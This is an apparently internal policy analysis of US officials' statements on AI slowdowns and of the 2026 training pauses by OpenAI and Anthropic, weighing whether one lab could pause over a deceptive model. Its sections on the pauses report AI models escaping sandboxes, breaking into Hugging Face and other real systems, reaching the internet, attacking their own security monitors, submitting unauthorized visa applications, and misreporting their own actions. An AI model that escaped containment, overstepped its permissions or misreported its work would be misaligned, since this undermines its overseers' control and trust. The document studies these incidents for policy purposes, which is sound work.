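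On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, dismissed Coxon's warning as "fear of data centers, fear of change" (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). He suggested that the free market and conversations with industry could deal with any harms, and repeated that the Pentagon must be able to use software "in an unconstrained way". According to BOL News, he was more accommodating six days later, suggesting that companies could voluntarily pause certain work.

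Trump answered Amodei on 13 September at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He also said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). In a social media post, he called the opposition to AI and data centers "a sick conspiracy" that pleased only China.

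Sacks, who still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, took a different position in a post to the heads of the labs. He wrote that he could not see what they saw, but that if their unreleased models were "scary enough that you think you should slow down", he supported their "decision to be responsible". In the rest of the post, he attacked the labs' motives and accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel". The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside* quotes the post at length. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, interpreted it as a dare.

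He repeated the point in an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he said of Amodei's worries. He said companies that could not make their products safe should "step aside for people who can do that". He also said he did not want to stop, and that China would race ahead if the country paused all development.

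On 20 September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told companies on Fox News to simply stop if they believe they are developing unsafe technology or do not want it to reach the world, according to 凤凰网. He also said that the government had the tools to deal with AI problems. He cited as an example a letter that summer that led a developer to take down a model until it had fixed a security flaw, the South Korean broadcaster SBS reported. He was referring to the June order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

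Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that he would not "stifle growth", and mocked predictions that AI could "kill us all". The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" for superintelligence, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He did not reject international dialogue, and he listed the government's testing work with frontier labs among its achievements.

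Also on 23 September, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital official, acknowledged at a Punchbowl News event that any new technology carries risks but said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) connected the remark to the calls for a slowdown. According to MeriTalk, Stanley also said the department wanted "to harness" the labs' commercial dominance.

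Two other senior officials made similar remarks that month. According to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that the United States must not lose the AI race, and that staying ahead was probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that no American should think a pause is "a good strategy", according to KUNR.

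On 29 September, a day after OpenAI confirmed it was delaying its newest model, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI. He said the race with China would have a winner and a loser, with no "second place", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

Michael returned to the subject on 4 November at a Wall Street Journal conference in Napa, California. He said that without a framework that gave the public confidence in the companies, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that "could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He seemed to regard voluntary good behavior by the labs as a way to keep Congress from acting.

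### What each official rejected

An official can object to all the American labs slowing down, to the military slowing its own use of AI, or to one company stopping because of a specific defect. The table sorts the main statements into these three categories.

| Speaker | All US labs slowing down | The military slowing its own use | One company stopping by choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman, May 2023 | Rejected, by Demarest's account | Rejected | Not addressed |
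| Vance, May 2025 | Doubted that it could work, because of China | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Trump, May 2026 | Rejected a review that would have delayed every leading lab | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Trump, September 2026 | Rejected | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Sacks, September 2026 | Rejected | Not addressed | Accepted |
| Michael, September 2026 | Dismissed the fears behind it | Rejected limits on lawful use | Accepted for "certain work" |
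| Kratsios, September 2026 | Rejected global control | Not addressed | Accepted |
| Meink, September 2026 | Rejected by implication | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Clayton, September 2026 | Rejected as a strategy | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Stanley, September 2026 | Rejected | Rejected by implication | Not addressed |

Nobody in the table objected to one company pausing alone, and the three who discussed it accepted it. Clayton came closest to objecting, since his remarks about a pause could also apply to a single lab's. But he was talking about what the country should do, and a lab that pauses to investigate a fault is not proposing a strategy for anyone else.

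Sacks wrote about "unreleased" models, and Kratsios spoke of technology that a company is still developing or does not want to release. Both descriptions fit a training pause or a release hold, but not switching off a model that the Pentagon already uses. Michael's "certain work" is vaguer, but he is unlikely to have meant switching off such a model, because he had spent the spring arguing that a supplier must never be able to switch off a military system. Our lab could quote all three men to support stopping training of its next model, but not to support withdrawing its current one.

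Sacks's acceptance also depended on the lab acting alone. If it persuaded its two closest rivals to stop as well, he would probably call the arrangement a cartel. Amodei had complained that competition makes it hard for any one company to slow down. Sacks and Kratsios replied that each company is free to do so, but the labs had mainly asked about coordination.

Sacks argued that America should not stop, because China would race ahead. Yet he told each lab to stop if it was afraid, although its American rivals would race ahead too. He can defend the difference on the grounds that it matters much more to Washington which country leads than which company does, so a cautious lab that loses its place to another American lab has done the country little harm. That defense helps a lab that wants to be left alone, but it also implies that the lab's pause would not make the technology safer, because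 the work would move elsewhere.

### The argument against unilateral disarmament

Stanley's phrase comes from the nuclear debates of the Cold War, in which one side giving up its weapons would have left it at the mercy of the other. Applied to AI, and filled in with what Trump and Sacks said, the argument has three premises:

1. America's lead in AI matters to its security.
2. China would not stop if America did.
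3. A pause would therefore cost America its lead.

It follows that America should not pause.

Meink's department shows why officials believe the first premise. The Air Force plans to field at least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design*. These uncrewed aircraft would take over many missions now flown by crewed fighters, and an air force that flies them with worse software than its opponent's is in trouble. But a lead is valuable only if the leading system does what its owner wants. If our lab is right that its unfinished model deceives people, finishing it would give America a lead in a system its own forces could not trust. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, answered the Pentagon with a related warning that a runaway AI could damage the department's systems as easily as anyone else's,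 Népszava reported.

Sacks replied that "these risks can be managed". If so, the first premise stands, and the lab should fix its model while it continues its work. Whether the risks can be managed in a given case depends on evidence inside the lab, which Sacks had conceded he could not see.

The second premise is plausible if America acts alone. A country that is several months behind has good reason to keep going while the leader waits, and Sacks thought it "pretty clear" that China would. But China's decision may depend on America's, so it might accept a joint pause even if it would ignore an American one. Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators, moves on to coordination among companies in democracies, and would eventually seek verifiable agreements with governments such as China's, according to The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion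 piece that opposes the plan. Officials can fairly answer that a joint pause would be hard to verify, because training runs happen in data centers that also do ordinary work.

By Sacks's own figure, China is six to nine months behind. If every American lab makes no progress during a pause and Chinese labs keep improving at their present rate, a two-month pause would use up between a fifth and a third of the lead. A six-month pause, the length the open letter asked for, would use up at least two-thirds of it and perhaps all. On these assumptions, the third premise is about right for a long national pause.

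The argument that a pause would shrink the country's lead mostly fails if our lab pauses alone. If our lab's American rivals are level with it, the country's lead does not shrink at all. If our lab is two months ahead of them, the lead shrinks by about two months at most, however long the pause lasts, because by then another American company has caught up. The argument therefore applies to our lab only if it is far ahead of every domestic competitor, or if they stop too.

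Trump's account of the race also weakens the third premise. On 29 September he said that America was leading "by a lot", whereas Sacks had put the lead at a few months. A country with a large lead can pause briefly and stay ahead. A lead of only a few months makes a pause look more dangerous, but it also makes the race look close enough that America could lose because its model was unreliable.

The word "disarmament" exaggerates what a training pause involves. A country disarms by giving up weapons it has, but a lab that stops training takes nothing away from the military. A pause is closer to a freeze on new weapons. Withdrawing a model from classified networks would be more like disarmament, which is another reason to expect officials to react much more strongly to a withdrawal than to a pause.

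### Would the argument rule out a slowdown with China?

An official who objects only to disarming unilaterally should be open to disarming jointly, at least if each side could verify what the other was doing. During the Cold War, American presidents who would never have given up their missiles alone signed treaties with Moscow to limit them. Senator Bernie Sanders has similarly called on Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to negotiate a pause in AI development and prohibit superintelligence.

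During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments reached a much smaller agreement, to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Axios and Reuters reported that the American announcement of 25 September also included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the following day, according to The Express Tribune. The incident channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks, but as reported it would not limit what either country trains.

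SBS reported that before the summit Kratsios had described the aim as avoiding shared risks, and had said the subject was on the agenda when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. If Chinese models trained in similar ways also turned out to deceive their users, the deception our lab found would be a shared risk of this kind, and the channel might be a way to raise it.

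Trump was less interested. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said on 29 September. His objection differs from Stanley's and would remain even if China promised to stop. It is also an odd objection for the country in the lead to make, because a freeze that both sides kept would preserve that lead and should be harder for the country behind to accept. Trump's position makes sense if he expects the lead to grow, or if he thinks China would cheat while American companies obeyed. He may also simply dislike limits.

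Other objections to a joint slowdown have little to do with China's behavior. The Blaze warned that an international regime could let foreign officials restrict what American AI systems may say. At the Security Council, Kratsios objected to a global regulator, which a verified agreement between two countries would not need. But he also told the council that Washington intended to pursue "permissionless innovation", and an official committed to that policy is unlikely to want Chinese inspectors in American data centers.

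Some officials would also oppose a mutual slowdown, so concern about unilateral disarmament does not explain everything officials have said. This matters for our lab mainly if it says it will stay paused until China pauses too, because it would then be waiting for an agreement that the president has shown little interest in negotiating.

### How far the remarks predict conduct

Stanley spoke hours before Xi was due to land in the United States. A Pentagon official was unlikely to suggest that day that America might slow down, whatever he thought of one lab's safety tests. Sacks and Kratsios were also speaking for effect. Telling a worried company to "just stop" is a good answer to a demand for regulation, and it carries little risk if the speaker expects the company to keep going. Neither man was committing himself to a plan for what to do if a lab did stop.

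If the government used the Defense Production Act to order our lab to resume training, the lab's lawyers could show the judge that the president's science adviser had publicly invited companies in its position to stop. That would not decide the case, but it would make it harder for the government to argue that the national defense required this particular model.

The midterm elections shaped what both sides said in September. Sacks told CBS that political actors had an incentive "to try and amplify the fear", and Kratsios accused the left in Congress of spreading alarm before the vote, SBS reported. Officials defending the president had the opposite incentive, to play the danger down. Sacks also has a financial interest, since his past investments include SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Still, the resistance to regulation was probably sincere, because Michael gave his warning about 535 legislators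 the day after the election, when it could no longer win votes.

General promises about speed have been a poor guide to what the government did. Three weeks after Trump refused to sign an order that might get in the way of America's lead, his Commerce Department took a leading American model off the market. In September he promised never to stifle AI, but that same month Kratsios cited the shutdown as proof that the government could act.

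Officials have followed through more reliably on specific threats against a named company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth carried out one of his two February threats against Anthropic within days. No official is known to have made such a threat over a training pause. The closest is Michael's vow to use export controls against labs that do not cooperate, but he did not say whether pausing would count as not cooperating.

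Private assurances deserve no more trust than public ones. A day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael was telling Amodei that a deal was close. If an official called a lab to say that its pause was fine, the lab would want to know whether his superiors agreed.

Sherman's refusal in 2023 came under an administration that has since left office, and Sacks had given up his White House post four months before he told the labs that they needed nobody's permission. He can advise the president but cannot stop an agency from acting. The remarks by Kratsios and Michael carry more weight for now because both are vice chairs of the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton, who runs it, has the most say of the three but is the only one who has not publicly discussed a company stopping on its own.

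## How officials responded when labs paused in 2026

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work several times, mostly because AI models had broken out of the environments meant to contain them. These pauses are the closest precedents for our lab's decision, so the government's reaction to them is better evidence than its speeches. The table lists the main pauses the two companies have made public.

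| Company and date | What stopped | Stated reason | Length and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July | Staff use of an unreleased model built for very long tasks | The model got around its restrictions | Length unpublished; limited use resumed several weeks before 20 July |
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools | OpenAI models had broken into another company | Resumed case by case; many still stopped on 18 August |
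| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The same break-in, and early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks; ended |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | Safeguards were not yet strong enough | Ended |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Some work on Astra, and its release | Possible "critical" hacking ability | 25 days until OpenAI cleared the release |
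| Anthropic, August | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Claude models had entered real systems during tests | Ended by 31 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | The same incidents | Several weeks; mostly ended by 31 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training and tool use of its most advanced models | A model in training had reached the internet | 11 days; ended 1 October |
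| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It misreported its own actions in some tests | No end date announced at the time |

### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's first halt involved a model that could work alone on a problem for hours or days. Staff told it to post the results of one test only on Slack, but the test's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company withdrew the model, turned its failures into new tests, and restored limited access once a monitor could watch a whole session and pause it.

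In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI stopped the riskiest research runs and then examined them one by one, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. The company complained of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

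In a separate case, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Its own safety policy then required it to slow development until stronger safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and cleared it for release with limits on its hacking functions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether models would attack the security systems around them instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test itself, and it credits Astra's better behavior to research that began well before the delay.

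Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during hacking tests because somebody had misconfigured an outside evaluator's environment. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet in one of its own tests. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. By 31 August the tests had resumed, but some of the riskiest training environments were still off, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

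The company had also frozen all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month in April, because faults were appearing faster than staff could fix them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Labs often pause work like this as part of ordinary engineering, and it is hard to imagine an official objecting.

OpenAI paused frontier training again on 20 September, after a model in training used a gap in the company's network settings to reach the internet. It set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out and resumed training on 1 October, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The agents found flaws in almost every service that still gave models some limited internet access, and OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without any access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes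 training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year and had not verified the company's repairs.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest match to the running example. But OpenAI had already cleared the original Astra, so the government kept its access to the company's best work and lost only an improvement.

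### What officials said about the pauses

Officials had little chance to react publicly to most of these pauses while they lasted. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause after it ended. The September pause began on 20 September, became public by the 25th and ended on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until 23 October. On 19 August, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own training pause was probably under way that day, but it became public about two weeks later, when Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second leading lab to reveal one.

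The clearest official comment on a particular pause concerned OpenAI's Astra model. A White House official told Axios on 7 August that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". The remark contains no praise or complaint and covers only the delayed release, although OpenAI had said it was also slowing the model's development.

The delay suited the administration. Officials had briefed selected companies that week on a framework for reviewing models before release, and OpenAI's 25-day delay was shorter than the 30 days that Trump's June order lets the government request. A few weeks earlier, officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after finding abilities similar to those behind the June order against Anthropic, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*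 (Nolan, 2026). They therefore had little basis for objecting that OpenAI was being too careful about hacking.

Business Standard and The Straits Times included no government comment on the pause in their reports on OpenAI's October resumption. This does not prove that officials were silent, since they may have called the company privately. Officials' general remarks in September were permissive, and on the day OpenAI paused, Kratsios happened to tell worried companies to simply stop.

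Officials were tougher about the incidents that led to the pauses. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over agents that had escaped their test environments, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. A lab under investigation for losing control of its models has an extra reason to pause and fix them, and an official who pressed it to hurry would be working against the FTC.

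### Whether the military lost service

The pauses are not known to have interrupted the military's access to the labs' models, and an interruption is unlikely because nearly all the stopped work involved models that customers did not yet have. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in August that work on its customer-facing products was continuing. The Pentagon added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on 31 August, three days after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. MeriTalk reported that on 23 September, during OpenAI's next pause, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's digital chief, called GenAI.mil "a huge win" and praised the department's relationship with the labs.

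Nobody has published what happened on the classified networks, so a small disruption there could have stayed secret. The pauses may also have affected customers after they ended. OpenAI warned that Astra's new safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If the Pentagon receives the same version, the checks would come close to a use restriction, but OpenAI's contract appears to allow them because the company controls its own safeguards. No official has publicly objected to the checks.

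### The labs ask for a way to slow down together

More than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing the automated development of AI, in case the world ever needed them. Unlike the 2023 open letter, which had asked labs to stop at once, it did not ask any company to slow down.

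The signers worried most about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of one later. Other experts told her that the labs were asking Washington because a company that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful rivals, and because only a neutral body can check that everyone has slowed down at once.

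In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. It argued in its revised policy that pausing alone while competitors carried on without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted by Axios. This is much like Sacks's point that a cautious lab can only step aside, but Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion, that the government should help every lab slow down together.

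In a post on 31 August, Anthropic wrote that a lab can pace itself by putting safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, as it said it had done that month. It added that pacing the whole field requires government and industry to coordinate, and it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this as soon as possible.

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further than the July statement. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, as MeriTalk quoted him. Altman and Musk also supported a slowdown, which gave it the public backing of three rival companies, but Trump rejected it the next day.

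The word "lawful" points to antitrust law, the obstacle behind Sacks's talk of a cartel. The FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, so its chairman could make a joint pause much easier or harder without any action by the security agencies.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, the government responded to the labs with the White House Accord, a one-page document that asks companies to supervise themselves more closely. Trump signed it with Musk and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Stan noted that the accord carried no penalties and no timeline. Trump praised the industry's speed that day, while OpenAI's September pause in training its best models was still in effect. OpenAI resumed training two days later.

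Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force the following Sunday. It had no budget or statutory powers, and it answered to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It could not order a lab to do anything, but its leaders could use the powers of their own offices, including Emil Michael's over Pentagon contracts and Ferguson's at the FTC.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts its 120 days from that meeting, which would end them around 12 February 2027, eleven days later than a count from Trump's announcement. The members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects:

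- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

A pause would fall under the last of these, if the advisers choose to discuss one. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stan, attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

That week the Force's leaders also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The Force's first case involved an unreleased Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test. Michael is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

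This could change how our lab's pause begins. If its testers find deception and the lab reports it, officials will hear about the defect before or along with the decision to stop. They could then judge the lab's reason for stopping, which would help a lab with strong evidence, but they would also have time to argue against stopping before the public knew. The warning helps the lab, because stopping a faulty model is an obvious corrective action. However, Michael would receive the reports, and in March he wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

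At a meeting with members of the Force on 3 December, all six signatories agreed to deadlines for the accord. By 31 December they were to set up an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for keeping models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held the first meeting of an independent board committee that reviews their compliance, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. None of the six companies had publicly asked for these dates, but the work resembles what OpenAI and Anthropic had already done during their pauses.

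### Is there a right or a duty to stop?

None of the measures reported so far gives a company the right to stop, or requires it to. The White House's summary of the December commitments covers controls, auditors and board oversight, but not what happens if a control fails. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six functions for it, none of which concerns a developer that halts its own work. They include organizing law enforcement involving AI, setting priorities to prevent misuse, and advising on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation".

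Detecting a dangerous model is of little use unless somebody can stop it. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if the company's monitors flag a likely breach and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An auditor reviewing such a rule will check whether staff actually pause. The accord may therefore make small stops routine, but it leaves open whether a company can stop a whole training run for six months.

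A company that paused for longer would also have a better record to show. Until now officials have had to either trust a lab's own test results or suspect, as Sacks did, that the lab was using fear of a model as a tactic against competitors. If our lab's outside auditor and board committee both confirmed the deception, that accusation would be harder to sustain, though a skeptic could point out that the auditor works for the company that hired it.

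On 4 November, Michael told a conference that the Force would publish, "in the next week or two", all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI labs, according to The Straits Times. The list might have settled part of the question, but it is unclear whether it came out. Bracewell's note of 23 November advised companies to keep up with an "ever-evolving regulatory landscape" but did not mention an official list, and neither did the White House's account of the December meeting. These omissions suggest a delay but do not prove it. If the list does appear, our lab's lawyers should check whether it includes the Defense Production Act and, if so, whether officials describe the act as a way to collect information or to compel work.

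### Congress

Some members of Congress want the opposite of what officials want. Senator Sanders's pause bill would legally require a company and its competitors to stop. That would remove the labs' main reason for carrying on, but Trump would be very unlikely to sign it. Tucker reported that other lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August. A narrower Defense Production Act would protect a paused lab more reliably than any official's assurance.

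### Why these pauses were an easy test

No official is known to have penalized a company for pausing in 2026 or compelled one to resume. This is evidence that officials would tolerate a pause, since the same administration had punished Anthropic within days of a refusal in February. The evidence is limited, though, because even officials who intended to break a long pause would probably have left these short ones alone.

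The pauses that ended lasted days or weeks. The longest of known length, Astra's, lasted 25 days. It used up at most a seventh of the American lead as Sacks had estimated it, and in fact much less, because other work continued. OpenAI has written that its training pause "did not halt all research", and the company kept running smaller experiments while its largest run was on hold.

Competitors also kept going. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses probably overlapped in August, so officials tolerated two leading labs partly stopping at once, perhaps without knowing it. But neither company had stopped completely, and the Pentagon could buy from Google and xAI, which had announced no similar pauses.

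The labs' reasons for stopping were also easy for officials to accept. Models had broken into real computer systems, a danger that security agencies understand and face themselves. A lab that stops because its model gives false accounts of its work cannot point to a victim. GPT-6.1 Astra is again the exception, since a fault of that kind helped keep it off the market and officials seem not to have objected. How they would treat a shelved model with no adequate substitute is unknown.

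### What a harder test would look like

Suppose our lab has the only American model that can reliably find flaws in a rival's military networks. It stops training the successor in March and says it will resume when it can explain the deception. By September it still cannot, and a Chinese lab has released a model as good as the one our lab is still selling. The Pentagon has no other supplier close to that level, and its commanders are asking when the next version will arrive.

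For every month that officials tolerated the pause, the government would now lose something they have said they care about. If they still left the lab alone, that would be strong evidence that one company can stop for as long as it thinks necessary. If they threatened its contracts or invoked the Defense Production Act, their response in the summer of 2026 would have shown only that they do not mind short pauses.

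Officials would face an even harder test if the deception also affected the current model and the lab switched it off during a conflict, or if Google and OpenAI paused in support. Nothing in 2026 came close to either case. A milder test may come sooner, because the six companies are supposed to have outside auditors by the end of December. If an auditor advises one of them to halt a major training run and the company agrees, officials will have to respond to a pause that their own accord helped cause.
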